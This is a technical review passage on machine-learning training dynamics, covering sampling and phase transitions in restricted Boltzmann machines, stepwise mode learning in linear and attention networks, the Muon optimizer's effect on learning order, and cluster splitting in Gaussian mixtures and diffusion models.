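The feedback between the layers that makes the susceptibility diverge also slows the chain. In an RBM with ±1 units, no biases and a single mode of strength w, each Gibbs step, which redraws both layers, multiplies a small overlap with the mode's direction by w². The relaxation time τ, the number of steps in which the overlap shrinks by a factor of e, is

τ = −1/ln(w²) ≈ 1/(1 − w²)

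For 0/1 units, w²/16 takes the place of w².

In general, τ ∝ |β − β_c|^(−νz), where ν describes how fast the correlation length grows near the critical point and z describes how fast the relaxation time grows with that length. Bachtis and colleagues use the mean-field values ν = 1/2 and z = 2, so τ is inversely proportional to the distance from the transition, as in the formula above.

Above the transition, a chain again relaxes quickly within one cluster, but it has to cross a gap to reach the other. The table uses the infinite-size formulas for τ, with a Gaussian hidden unit.

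| w² (or w²/16) | Steps to forget the start within a cluster | Centre of a cluster compared with the gap, for 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | no gap |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | no gap |
| 0.99 | 99 | no gap |
| 1.01 | 50 | 1.1 times as likely |
| 1.1 | 5 | 800 times as likely |
| 1.5 | 1 | 10⁵⁰ times as likely |

In a finite network, τ peaks at a value of order √N, which is a few tens of steps for 1,000 units. The slowdown at the critical point is therefore manageable at this size, but the usual 1 to 10 steps per update are too few. The gap is a much bigger problem, because the time to cross it grows exponentially with the number of units.

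Bachtis and colleagues measured relaxation times in MNIST networks at several image sizes and found that they rose with the first singular value as the power law predicts. With their fitted critical value of 4.45, the formula gives about 5 steps at a singular value of 4 and 44 steps at 4.4. The 100 steps they used per update are therefore enough for most of this rise, whereas 10 would be too few from about 4.23 onwards.

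### How slow chains distort the gradient

Persistent chains lag behind the weights. Near a transition, the variance of the model's true distribution rises steeply, but the chains still have the smaller variance of a slightly earlier model. The model term is therefore too small, so the mode keeps growing when it should be slowing down.

After the split, errors in the sizes of the clusters can also go undetected. Suppose the data fall equally into two clusters and half of the chains sit in each. The gradient then doesn't correct the cluster sizes, even if the model's true distribution has drifted to 90% in one cluster and 10% in the other. The drift would show up only if chains crossed the gap between the clusters. Béreux and colleagues report that persistent contrastive divergence often fails on clustered data because its chains move away from the model's true distribution.

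### Training in and out of equilibrium

Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021), in *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, studied what happens when k, the number of steps per update, is too small. They trained RBMs with 500 hidden units on MNIST for about 200,000 updates, restarting all chains from random configurations at every update. They measured the mixing time both by how long a chain stayed correlated with its own past and by how long chains started from random configurations took to give the same results as chains started from data.

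The mixing time grew throughout training. Once it exceeded k, training left what they call the equilibrium regime:

| Gibbs steps per update, k | Updates before training left equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 |
| 500 | about 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 100,000 |

A thousand times more sampling per update thus extended the equilibrium regime only a hundredfold.

Networks trained out of equilibrium produced their best samples after about k steps from a random start, and the samples then got worse. A network trained with k = 10 produced recognizable digits after 10 steps, but too many 1s after much longer sampling. This happens because the gradient compares the data with samples taken after k steps, so it vanishes when their correlations match, however the chain behaves afterwards. Training therefore fits the first k steps of the sampling process rather than the distribution defined by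 the weights.

On MNIST, the short-run recipe gave better samples than persistent chains with fewer than 1,000 steps per update, but it is unsuitable for anyone who wants to interpret the weights as a description of the data. The likelihood alone doesn't reveal this problem. A network trained by contrastive divergence with 10 steps reached a high likelihood but could not generate a single digit from a random start. Decelle and colleagues found the same two regimes in the other datasets they examined, nine in all.

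The mixing time in these experiments rises throughout training, so critical slowing down is only part of the difficulty. Training out of equilibrium makes the network's final distribution worse, but it doesn't stop the cascade. The modes in Bachtis and colleagues' MNIST networks still emerged in order with 10 steps per update.

### A minimum sampling speed

In the spherical Boltzmann machine, Tulinski and colleagues can calculate how fast the sampler has to be. They let a single persistent chain x(t) move while the couplings W(t) change, and write ν for the amount of sampling per weight update. Solving the training equation for W gives

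W(t) = noise + (1/γ)(1 − exp(−γt/2)) C − (K/2) ∫ exp(−γ(t−u)/2) x(u)x(u)ᵀ/N du

Here γ is again the weight decay, K is the number of data vectors and C is their correlation matrix. The integral runs over the chain's past, from u = 0 to t, and enters with a minus sign, so the couplings push the chain away from configurations it has recently visited. A fast chain spreads this push over all the configurations the model favours, and the integral approximates the correct model term. If the chain is slow, the push is concentrated around its recent position and can drive it away from the direction it should settle on.

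Training has a condensed stationary solution only above the critical speed. Below it, training settles on a biased model. The critical value of ν depends on weight decay and training noise, so no single number of steps prevents this bias in every case. The calculation also starts the chain with a small overlap with the data's main direction. From a random start, the chain could take much longer to find that direction.

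Slow sampling also changes the course of training. The top eigenvalue at first follows the same curve as with fast sampling, then overshoots its equilibrium value and slowly returns to it. Its eigenvector stays aligned with the data for longer than with fast sampling, but ends up less well aligned. The model's error falls almost to the level that fast sampling achieves, then rises and settles at a higher value. Stopping early therefore helps when the sampler is slow, and the early growth law gives a ν-independent estimate of the best stopping time. Early stopping doesn't help in this setting when sampling is perfect.

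Tulinski and colleagues found the same pattern in small RBMs whose partition functions they could compute exactly. They also trained Potts Boltzmann machines on protein sequences at different sampling speeds. The top modes of the weights again overshot, and their overlaps with the data settled below the best achievable values. The agreement is qualitative, and they do not derive a critical speed for the protein models.

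### Skipping the first transitions

The principal directions of the data are known before training, so a network does not have to learn the first few by crossing transitions. Béreux and colleagues start with a low-rank weight matrix, which has only a few modes, and fix the visible directions of these modes to the first d principal directions. The probability of a visible configuration then depends only on its magnetizations along these directions and along one more direction, which the visible biases control.

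With so few variables, a computer can tabulate the whole distribution on a grid without a Gibbs chain. To make the fitting easy, Béreux and colleagues replace ln cosh x with |x| − ln 2, which is accurate for large |x|. Each hidden unit then contributes a term proportional to the distance from a hyperplane in the d-dimensional space. They choose a large family of hyperplanes in advance and learn only their strengths and the visible biases. This problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in an inferior local optimum. They then convert the result into RBM weights and continue with ordinary training.

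The grid limits the method to about four directions. With 100 points along each axis, for example, four directions already need 100 million points.

Béreux and colleagues compared networks with and without this pre-training. Both used the same learning rate and batch size, with 100 Gibbs steps per update. On the clustered datasets, the pre-trained networks gave the clusters the correct proportions and reached a higher likelihood on test data. Pre-training helped little on faces and the full MNIST set.

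Their paper describes the overall cost as very similar, but its own timings show a clear increase:

| Data | Standard training | With pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0 and 1 | 101 s | 258 s |
| Genomes | 106 s | 266 s |
| Ising magnet configurations | 62 s | 104 s |
| MNIST, all digits | 106 s | 234 s |
| CelebA, 32×32 pixels | 119 s | 3,134 s |

The method takes about 2.5 times as long on the genomes, which is reasonable because standard training gets their clusters wrong. On CelebA it takes 26 times as long and brings little improvement, and nearly all the extra time goes into fitting four directions. Pre-training also leaves the later transitions in place. Béreux and colleagues note that the chains fall out of equilibrium in long runs anyway, and they suggest combining the method with better samplers.

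*Thermodynamic Regulation of Finite-Time Gibbs Training in Energy-Based Models* (Süleymanoğlu, 2026) instead proposes adjusting the sampling temperature during training. The rule raises the temperature when fewer units than usual change value between Gibbs steps. On MNIST, it gave a larger effective number of independent samples than a fixed temperature did. The supporting theorem shows that chains freeze if the inputs to the units grow without limit, but not that ordinary training makes them grow this way. The rule can also fail to detect that a chain is trapped in one cluster, because the overall rate at which units change value can stay high.

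### Why changing the temperature can cause a jump

Even a well-trained network is hard to sample if its clusters are far apart. For networks trained on the 0 and 1 digits, the genomes and the Ising magnet, Béreux and colleagues estimate that plain Gibbs sampling would need at least 10⁶ to 10⁷ steps. A standard remedy is parallel tempering, which runs copies of the network at several temperatures and occasionally swaps their configurations. Hot copies move freely between clusters, so a configuration can travel to a high temperature and return in a different cluster.

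This works well for two mirror-image clusters, as in the Mattis model, where raising the temperature has the same effect as undoing the training. Real clusters usually differ in how tight they are. A tight cluster contains fewer configurations than a broad one, so it must have a lower energy to have the same total probability. If S is the logarithm of the number of configurations in a cluster and E is their typical energy, the cluster has weight exp(S − βE).

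Suppose a network of 1,000 units has a tight and a broad cluster that are equally likely at β = 1, with energies that differ by 0.1 per unit. At lower β, the broad cluster is exp(100(1 − β)) times as likely as the tight one, or about 150 times at β = 0.95 and 22,000 times at β = 0.9. The hot copies almost never visit the tight cluster, so they cannot help other configurations reach it. In a very large network, even a tiny change in temperature shifts nearly all the probability to one cluster, which is a discontinuous transition.

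Training changes the weights and biases together, and the gradient pushes the samples towards the data at every stage. If the model term of the gradient is accurate, both clusters keep roughly the right share of the probability from the moment they separate. The clusters approach each other and merge continuously when the training path is retraced. This is not guaranteed, since first-order transitions have been reported for some low-dimensional data. Bachtis and colleagues also warn that changing the biases alone can cause a jump, as an applied field does in the hysteresis experiments.

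### Sampling along the training path

Béreux and colleagues therefore swap configurations between checkpoints saved during training, a method they call parallel trajectory tempering. Let D(x) be the energy of configuration x in the later checkpoint minus its energy in the earlier one. A proposed swap succeeds with probability

min(1, exp( D(x_later) − D(x_earlier) ))

where x_later and x_earlier are the configurations that the two checkpoints currently hold. The partition functions cancel, so the rule needs only energies, and it leaves the distribution of every checkpoint unchanged. The earliest checkpoint generates a single cloud, which is easy to sample. If training began with a low-rank network, the method can draw completely new configurations from that network at every step.

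The checkpoints must be close enough for swaps to succeed. Béreux and colleagues save a new checkpoint when the success rate of swaps with the last saved one drops to about 25%. Any target between 20% and 50% required similar total computation.

They counted how often 1,000 chains jumped between clusters in networks trained on the three datasets above. For the same total number of Gibbs steps across all copies, swapping along the training path produced more jumps than plain Gibbs sampling, two versions of parallel tempering and a method that uses a stack of additional RBMs. The advantage was largest for the genomes. The slowest relaxation time of the swapping process was 48 steps for the genomes and 258 for the digits 0 and 1. Each of these steps updates every checkpoint, so comparing these times with plain Gibbs steps requires multiplying them by the number of checkpoints.

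The same path also makes the likelihood cheaper to estimate. When an update changes the energy from E to E′, the partition function changes by the factor

Z′/Z = ⟨exp(E(x) − E′(x))⟩

averaged over samples from the network before the update. Multiplying these factors from the start of training, where Z is known, gives the current Z. It takes one extra Gibbs step per update, compared with the 100 steps that training already uses. In networks with at most 20 hidden units, where an exact calculation is possible, this estimate was more accurate than the usual one based on temperature.

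### Building a family tree from the splits

If clusters split in two during training, the sequence of splits can be used to classify the data. In *Unsupervised hierarchical clustering using the learning dynamics of RBMs*, Decelle, Seoane and Rosset (2023) build a tree from about 500 saved checkpoints. Starting with the most trained network, they assign each data vector to a cluster by repeatedly applying mean-field equations, which update the average value of each unit from the averages of the others. Vectors that reach the same fixed point belong to the same cluster.

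These fixed points then become the starting values for the next earlier checkpoint. Some that were separate now converge to the same point, and each merger becomes a branching of the tree. This continues until only one fixed point remains. Working backwards matters because the equations for a highly trained network can have spurious solutions that do not correspond to clusters, and these tend to merge with genuine clusters at earlier checkpoints. Classifying the data afresh at each checkpoint produced worse trees.

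On the human genome data, the tree separated people by continental origin quite well, although it sometimes mixed Europeans and Americans. It almost never separated populations within a continent, except for Peruvians and Finns. Decelle and colleagues could separate some of the other populations by training a new RBM on data from one continent alone.

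## Do linear and feed-forward networks learn directions in the same order?

Feed-forward networks compute an output from an input, and people usually train them on examples with known correct outputs, called targets. Simple networks of this type also learn one direction after another when they start from small weights. The order depends on how strongly each input direction correlates with the targets, whereas in an RBM, which has no targets, it depends on the variance of the data along each direction.

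### The two-layer linear network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case of a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. Its output is W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers. Training minimizes half the average squared error. Suppose the inputs are whitened, so that every input direction has variance 1 and different directions are uncorrelated. With small learning steps, gradient descent then gives

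τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(R − W₂W₁), τ dW₂/dt = (R − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

Here τ is a time constant set by the learning rate, and R is the input-output correlation matrix, which contains the average product of each target with each input. Each mode of R has an input direction, an output direction and a singular value s.

If the weights start out aligned with these modes, each mode evolves on its own. Let c be its strength in the first layer and b its strength in the second. Then

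τ dc/dt = b(s − cb), τ db/dt = c(s − cb)

Multiplying the first equation by c and the second by b makes the right-hand sides equal, so c² − b² never changes. Layers that start balanced, with c = b, therefore stay balanced. For the strength of the mode in the whole network, a = cb, the product rule gives

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

While a is small, it grows as exp(2st/τ). It levels off at a = s, where the network reproduces the correlation exactly. Starting from a₀, the mode is half learned at

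t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

For a₀ = 0.001 and two modes with s = 3 and s = 1, the times in units of τ are:

| Singular value s | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.33 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |

When the first mode is half learned, the second has reached only 1.4% of its final strength. As the network learns the first mode, the part of the error that training can remove falls from 5 to about 0.5. Learning the second mode removes the rest.

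As in the RBM, the waiting time comes from having two layers, because each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights as a factor. A single-layer linear network lacks this factor. Its modes follow s(1 − exp(−t/τ)) and are all half learned at the same time, 0.69τ.

Real training starts from random weights, which are not aligned with the modes. Saxe and colleagues simulated training from small random weights and found that the modes still emerged in the predicted order, both in linear networks and in a network with tanh hidden units.

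### The order depends on the targets

Without whitening, the variance V of an input direction also enters the equation. Suppose each principal direction of the inputs affects its own output, with a coefficient B. Its correlation with the target is s = VB, and the mode equation becomes

τ da/dt = 2a(s − Va)

The mode now levels off at the correct value, a = B. The table compares three directions, each again starting from a₀ = 0.001, with times in units of τ.

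| Direction | Input variance V | Coefficient B | Correlation s | Half learned at | Half learned at, after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 4.3 | 16.7 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| C | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The supervised network learns B first, then C, then A, although A has by far the largest variance. A linear RBM with unit variances would learn A, then B, and would never learn C, which is exactly at its threshold. If the targets did not depend on A, the supervised network would never learn A.

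Whitening replaces each correlation VB with √V·B, which puts direction C ahead of direction B. With whitened inputs, the RBM would learn no directions, because none would exceed the threshold. In a linear autoencoder the target is the input itself, so B = 1 and the network again learns directions in order of input variance.

When the targets depend on the inputs nonlinearly, the matrix R may contain none of the relevant structure. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, study inputs whose directions all have equal variance, so only the target can determine the order in which directions are learned. They define a target's leap as the size of the step it requires beyond what the network has already learned. For inputs of ±1, the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each term adds one new input to the previous term. The target x₁x₂x₃ alone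 has a leap of 3, and it has zero correlation with each individual input. For d inputs, they conjecture that learning time grows roughly as d² for the first target and d³ for the second, and they prove a version of this for certain functions of Gaussian inputs under extra conditions on the training.

### Plateaus near saddle points

When all the weights are zero, the gradient is zero, but some small changes to the weights reduce the error, so this point is a saddle point rather than a minimum. Training from small weights begins near this saddle and leaves it along the fastest-growing direction. Once the network has learned that direction, it can approach another saddle, where the gradient is again nearly zero but a further direction remains to be learned. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle learning, and the error plateaus while the network is near each saddle.

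These saddles are points in the space of weights. They differ from the saddle points of the RBM's free energy in the two-pattern example, which separated clusters of samples at fixed weights.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain why a wide network has so many saddles. Take a trained narrow network and replace one hidden unit with two copies, giving one copy a third of its output weight and the other two thirds. The wider network computes the same function, and its gradient is still zero. Any stationary point of a narrow network therefore reappears in wider ones, usually as a saddle. Zhang and colleagues prove this for fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, including those in deep networks. (An attention layer combines information from different positions in a sequence, and its units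 are called heads.)

They also prove that two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrower one as long as units keep sharing the same weights during training. In linear networks, the units' weights only need to be linearly dependent, so low-rank weights count as simple there.

Neither result shows that training passes near these points. To address this, Zhang and colleagues use partly heuristic arguments to analyse two-layer networks in which a unit's response is linear or quadratic in its incoming weights. In the linear case, if the weights start at size ε and the top two singular values are s₁ and s₂, the weights along the second direction still have size ε^(1−s₂/s₁) when the first has been learned. In the worked example, the weights in each layer start at √0.001 = 0.032, so the estimate is 0.032^(2/3) =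 0.1. The actual value is 0.12 when the first direction is half learned.

In the quadratic case, by contrast, single units can emerge one at a time. A unit's weight grows roughly as dv/dt = v², so a unit with twice the weight grows four times as fast. If two units start at 0.01 and 0.005, the first reaches 1 at t = 99, when the second is still at 0.0099. Under exponential growth, the second would be at 0.5 when the first reached 1. The order in which units become large therefore depends on their starting weights, even when all directions are equally strong.

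Linear attention, a simplified form of attention, belongs to the quadratic case. In simulations with three singular values, making the values equal removed every plateau except the first from a fully connected linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in linear attention. Adding units to the linear network had little effect, while adding heads to linear attention shortened its plateaus, because the largest random starting values are closer together when there are more of them.

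Based on the theory, Zhang and colleagues also expect that networks with tanh units generally do not move from saddle to saddle. These networks behave like linear networks at first and develop rank-one weights, but such weights do not keep a tanh network on a path equivalent to that of a one-unit network. Their expectation is compatible with the earlier tanh simulations, because modes can emerge in order without training coming close to a saddle.

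Much less is proved for deep networks. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) study how networks whose units pass on only positive inputs escape the saddle at zero weights. Along the best escape direction, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other. This bound is only 2 in layer 16, so the guaranteed bias towards a single direction can be weak. Later saddles in these networks have been suggested but not proved.

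### Predicting when each feature appears

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) turns this description into an algorithm that predicts the time and size of each drop in the error. The algorithm divides neurons into active and dormant ones, with the dormant neurons' weights still close to zero. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction in which its output correlates best with the remaining error, and its weights grow at a rate set by that correlation. When a neuron's weights become large enough, it joins the active neurons, which then adjust together until the error stops falling. This changes the remaining error, so the dormant neurons then turn towards a different direction. An active neuron can also shrink back to zero and become dormant again, so the number of learned features may not increase at every step.

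Kunin and colleagues prove that, for diagonal linear networks, the algorithm matches gradient descent as the initial weights approach zero. In these networks, each input has its own pair of weights, and inputs interact only through the error. For fully connected linear networks with inputs that are not whitened, they offer a conjecture that agreed well with their simulations.

The conjecture assumes that the network reaches the best map of each rank in turn, which cannot be true for all data. In the table above, the best rank-one map uses direction C, which reduces the error by 1.125, compared with 0.5 for B. But small weights align with B first because its correlation is larger, and the quickest way to reduce the error from there is to add C as a second direction.

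In linear attention, the algorithm reproduces an earlier result on a regression task. Each sequence contains inputs and outputs related by a new random vector of coefficients, and the network must predict the output for one more input. The network learns the principal directions of the inputs in order of variance. This fits the rule that correlation with the target sets the order, because the random coefficients are, on average, equally strong in every direction.

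The clearest nonlinear example is modular addition, or addition on a clock face. Kunin and colleagues represent each number by a cyclic shift of a fixed template vector and train a network whose neurons square their inputs. In one experiment, the template had 20 entries and was made of three waves with Fourier amplitudes 10, 5 and 2.5. The network's 18 neurons learned the waves in that order, in groups sharing a frequency. The theory predicts that the error falls by 5, then 1.25, then 0.31. Because all shifts of the template occur equally often, these waves are also principal directions of the inputs. The derivation assumes that a group of neurons becomes active at once, although the algorithm activates neurons one at a time.

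### Detachment in a network with a teacher

Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, look at the weights instead of the error. Their solvable model is a single-layer linear network with whitened inputs and unlimited data. The targets come from a teacher matrix W* of rank one and strength 1, and the student starts from random weights. Each gradient step of size ε gives

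W(new) = (1 − ε)W + εW*

After t steps, the initial noise has shrunk by a factor of (1 − ε)ᵗ, and the weights contain a fraction 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ of the teacher matrix. An eigenvalue of WWᵀ leaves the noise band at

t = ln(1 + r^(1/4) σ) / (−ln(1 − ε))

where r is the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs, and σ² is the variance of the initial weights multiplied by the number of inputs. This is the same BBP transition that decides whether a signal stands out from limited data, with the random starting weights as the noise.

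For r = 0.5 and σ = 1, the eigenvalue first stands out after 61 steps with ε = 0.01, 6 steps with ε = 0.1, and 3 steps with ε = 0.25. For any ε above 0.46, one step is enough. At ε = 1, the student reaches the teacher in one step. For ε between 1 and 2, it oscillates as it converges to the teacher, and for ε above 2, training diverges.

The eigenvalue's detachment is a sharp transition for large matrices, but the error falls smoothly throughout. The eigenvalue detaches when the weights contain 46% of the teacher matrix, whatever the step size. Eigenvalues can also detach at different times even when the network learns their modes simultaneously. For example, if the teacher has two modes with strengths 3 and 1, a single-layer network learns the same fraction of both at every moment, but the stronger mode's eigenvalue detaches when that fraction is 22% and the weaker mode's when it is 46%.

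Park and colleagues calculate the effect of the first training step in tanh and ReLU networks. In simulations, the boundaries they obtain still separated successful from unsuccessful training after 75 steps. With limited data, a narrower range of step sizes detaches an eigenvalue from the band, and an eigenvalue that detaches at one step size can rejoin the band at a larger one.

They also trained ReLU networks with one and three hidden layers to predict people's ages from about 20,000 face images. The networks predicted well only with intermediate step sizes and initial variances. In that range, the leading directions of the first layer were similar across runs with different random starts, which indicates that they came from the data. But these directions differed from the principal directions of the images.

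At somewhat larger step sizes, training still converged but predictions were worse, and the first layer did recover the principal directions. Park and colleagues attribute this to an error signal that fluctuates too much to carry information about age. Each update is the error multiplied by the input image, so the weights pick up the images' variance pattern even when the error is random. Alignment with the principal directions can therefore be a sign that training has failed in a supervised network.

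These tests examine which directions the first layer has learned under different settings. They do not establish that eigenvalues in the face networks detach one by one in a predicted order. Park and colleagues also leave open which class the transition belongs to in practical networks.

### What these networks share with the RBM

The linear network and the RBM have nearly the same early dynamics. The RBM uses one weight matrix in both directions, from visible to hidden units and back, so it resembles a two-layer network whose layers are always balanced. In both, small modes grow exponentially, and a spectrum determines which mode grows fastest. The RBM's weights also start near a saddle, since its gradient is zero when all weights are zero.

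A feed-forward network of the type discussed here produces one output for each input, so it has no distribution of samples that could split into clusters. It therefore has no magnetization or susceptibility along a learned direction. When a linear network learns a mode, the function it computes changes smoothly.

The drop is also steep for a different reason. In a phase transition, the change becomes sharper as the number of units grows. In the two-layer linear network, a mode takes 2.2τ/s to rise from 10% to 90%, regardless of width. Smaller initial weights lengthen the wait before the rise but not the rise itself, so the drop looks steeper on a plot of the whole training run. In the limit of vanishing initial weights, with time rescaled to match the longer wait, the error falls in jumps. This limit exists even for a network with a handful of units, so a sharp drop in the error is not evidence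 of a thermodynamic transition.

### Larger initial weights

With a₀ = 0.1 instead of 0.001, the mode with s = 3 is half learned at 0.56τ and the mode with s = 1 at 1.10τ. The weaker mode is already 10% learned at the start, so the two rises overlap with no plateau between them. With a₀ = 0.5, the weaker mode starts half learned, so the half-learning times no longer show which mode is learned first.

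Simulations by Zhang and colleagues show the same gradual change with random starting weights. When these weights are of intermediate size, the plateaus become less distinct, but the network still learns approximately in order of complexity. Large random weights generally remove the stages.

The rank of the starting weights matters as well as their size. Zhang and colleagues also started linear networks from large weights of low rank, with a small perturbation. The error fell exponentially from the start, without an initial plateau, and then went through plateaus and drops as before. When the starting weights already had the rank that the task required, the error fell quickly in a single stage. This smooth exponential fall ended in the same kind of low-rank solution as stepwise learning, although researchers often take such a fall as a sign that a network is barely changing its features.

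### Optimizers that remove the order

The training described so far follows the gradient directly. Muon, an optimizer that developers now use for some large language models, instead takes the matrix of proposed weight changes and sets all its nonzero singular values to approximately 1. Strong and weak directions therefore receive updates of about the same size.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, examine what this does to the order of learning. For the theory they use a simplified version without momentum. In the two-layer linear network, b and c then grow at constant speed instead of exponentially, and the strength of every unfinished mode is

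a(t) = (√a₀ + t)²

with time in units set by the learning rate. All modes grow together until each reaches its own s, so the weakest finishes first. In the example, the mode with s = 1 is complete at t = 0.97, when the mode with s = 3 has reached a third of its final strength. The stronger mode finishes at t = 1.70. Training no longer waits near saddles, which makes it faster, but the order of completion is reversed. In linear attention, the heads also grow together at equal speed if their weights start aligned with the principal directions. There, however, the heads for directions with more variance still finish first, because they need smaller weights.

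Dragutinović and colleagues added a pixel to each MNIST digit, at a position that revealed the label. They trained a convolutional network on these images and tested it on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, ordinary stochastic gradient descent did better than Muon, because it learned the digit's shape first and relied on the pixel only later, while Muon learned both features from the start. When the pixel was bright, it became the stronger feature and Muon did better, so learning the strongest feature first helps only if that feature is the useful one.

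The second task tests whether a network finds structure common to several problems. A linear network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, all connected through one shared layer, and was trained on 14 of the 49 combinations. The underlying task was the same for every combination. Gradient descent found a shared solution of rank 4 that also worked for the 35 unseen combinations. The simplified Muon fitted the training combinations equally well but failed on most of the others, and its shared layer had a higher effective rank.

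A small transformer gave a similar result. It learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and was tested on steps of −2. When trained with gradient descent, it counted in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but when trained with Muon, it did poorly. These tasks are small and were chosen to expose a difference between the optimizers. Dragutinović and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to train large models stably with plain stochastic gradient descent, so the comparison cannot simply be repeated at that scale.

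They trace the simplified rule to Carlson, Cevher and Carin, who proposed it in 2015 for training RBMs. In the two-pattern example, with an exact gradient, the rule would make both modes grow at the same constant speed. If the modes started equally strong, they would reach the critical singular value together, and the samples would go from one cluster directly to four, even though the data and the final distribution would be the same as before.

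## Do mixture, diffusion and language models learn in a similar sequence?

Gaussian mixtures come close to the RBM's cascade, because their clusters split one after another along principal directions, at thresholds set by variances. Diffusion models also show splits, but these occur while a trained model generates a sample, so they don't show the order in which the model learned. Researchers have found that language models learn simple statistics before complex ones, which is a weaker property than a cascade of phase transitions.

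### Clusters that split as the temperature falls

A Gaussian mixture describes data as K round clouds, each with its own centre μₖ. Suppose all clouds have equal weight and the same variance σ², which we choose by hand. The usual fitting method, expectation-maximization (EM), repeatedly divides each data vector x among the clouds in proportion to exp(−|x − μₖ|²/2σ²), then moves each centre to the average of the data, weighted by that cloud's shares. In annealing, we start with a large σ² and lower it slowly, so σ² acts as a temperature. At first every vector belongs almost equally to every cloud, and all the centres are at the mean of the data.

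To find when they separate, put the mean at zero and displace the centres slightly. To first order, cloud k's share of a vector x is

(1/K) ( 1 + xᵀ(μₖ − μ̄)/σ² )

where μ̄ is the average of the centres. Inserting this into the second step gives

μₖ(new) = (1/σ²) C (μₖ − μ̄)

with C the correlation matrix of the data. Along a principal direction with eigenvalue Λ, each iteration therefore multiplies the distance between centres by Λ/σ². The distance shrinks while σ² is above Λ and grows once σ² is below it. As σ² falls, the centres first separate when it passes the largest eigenvalue, and they move apart along the leading principal direction.

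This derivation comes from Bonnaire, Decelle and Aghanim (2020), *Cascade of Phase Transitions for Multi-Scale Clustering*, with the average of the centres written out. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (2026) reaches the same threshold from the free energy's curvature, which is proportional to 1 − Λ/σ², and traces the result to 1990 work on annealing.

The link with the magnet is exact in the simplest case. If the data lie at +d and −d on a line and two centres sit at +a and −a, EM stops moving the centres when

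a = d tanh(ad/σ²)

With m = a/d and β = d²/σ², this is the Curie-Weiss equation. Unlike the magnet's transition, which is sharp only for infinitely many units, this split is sharp even with two data vectors, because EM follows a deterministic rule and nothing fluctuates. Varying the system size would therefore not test anything here.

The threshold also applies only to small displacements of the centres. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit* proves that the single-cluster solution is the only one when σ² exceeds the squared diameter of the data, which can be far above Λ. When σ² lies between these two values, a better solution with separated centres could already exist, and the centres would then jump to it.

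After the first split, each group of coinciding centres represents part of the data. The next split comes roughly when σ² reaches the largest eigenvalue of that part's own correlation matrix. For four equal-sized clusters at (±4, ±1), each with variance 0.25 in every direction, the eigenvalues of the whole dataset are 16.25 and 1.25. The centres split left from right at σ² = 16.25, and each half splits again near 1.25, giving one, two and then four clusters. Below 0.25, centres start to separate inside the clusters and describe random scatter.

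Bonnaire and colleagues distinguish real splits from this last kind by tracking the largest eigenvalue of the data assigned to each centre, divided by σ². After a real split, this ratio falls below 1 because each centre now represents a smaller group. After a split inside a cluster, it rises above 1. With 25 centres, they recovered all five clusters of an artificial dataset, even when they used 30% of the points or fewer. In another dataset, with ten clusters arranged in three groups, the groups appeared first. But when the data varied continuously along the branches of a tree, the sharp splits disappeared.

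So far, the person running the algorithm has lowered the temperature, whereas an RBM's weights grow on their own during training. But a mixture also learns directions in order over iterations when σ² is fixed. With σ² = 1 in the four-cluster example, the distance between centres initially grows 16.25-fold per iteration along the first direction and 1.25-fold along the second. Starting from 0.001, the distance takes about 3 iterations to reach 1 along the first direction and about 31 along the second.

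### Splits while a diffusion model generates

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Most work on phase transitions in diffusion models concerns changes over generation time, as a finished model produces one sample, rather than over training time, as the weights change.

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, start from the noising process. After time t, a data vector a has become

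x(t) = e^(−t) a + √(1 − e^(−2t)) z

where z is Gaussian noise of variance 1. Along the leading principal direction, the data contribute a variance of Λe^(−2t) and the noise contributes 1 − e^(−2t). At large t the noise hides which class a vector came from. Generation runs this process backwards, so a sample commits to a class at about the time when the two contributions are equal. For large Λ this gives

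t_S = ½ ln Λ

which they call the speciation time.

The condition is close to the one for mixtures. If we multiply x(t) by e^t, the noised data form a mixture with one cloud of variance e^(2t) − 1 around each data vector. Removing noise lowers that variance, as annealing does. Here, however, the centres are fixed, and the peak of the total density splits.

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, had already analysed a dataset of two points, +1 and −1. They found that the places where the net push on a sample is zero satisfy a condition much like the magnet's Curie-Weiss equation. Zero stops being stable when e^(−t) passes 0.64. The density develops two peaks only when e^(−t) reaches 0.71, because the generating process pushes samples outwards as well as up the density. For two points much further apart, the two criteria still differ by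 about 0.35 time units. That hardly matters when t_S is large, but it means that the exact time of a split depends on how the split is defined.

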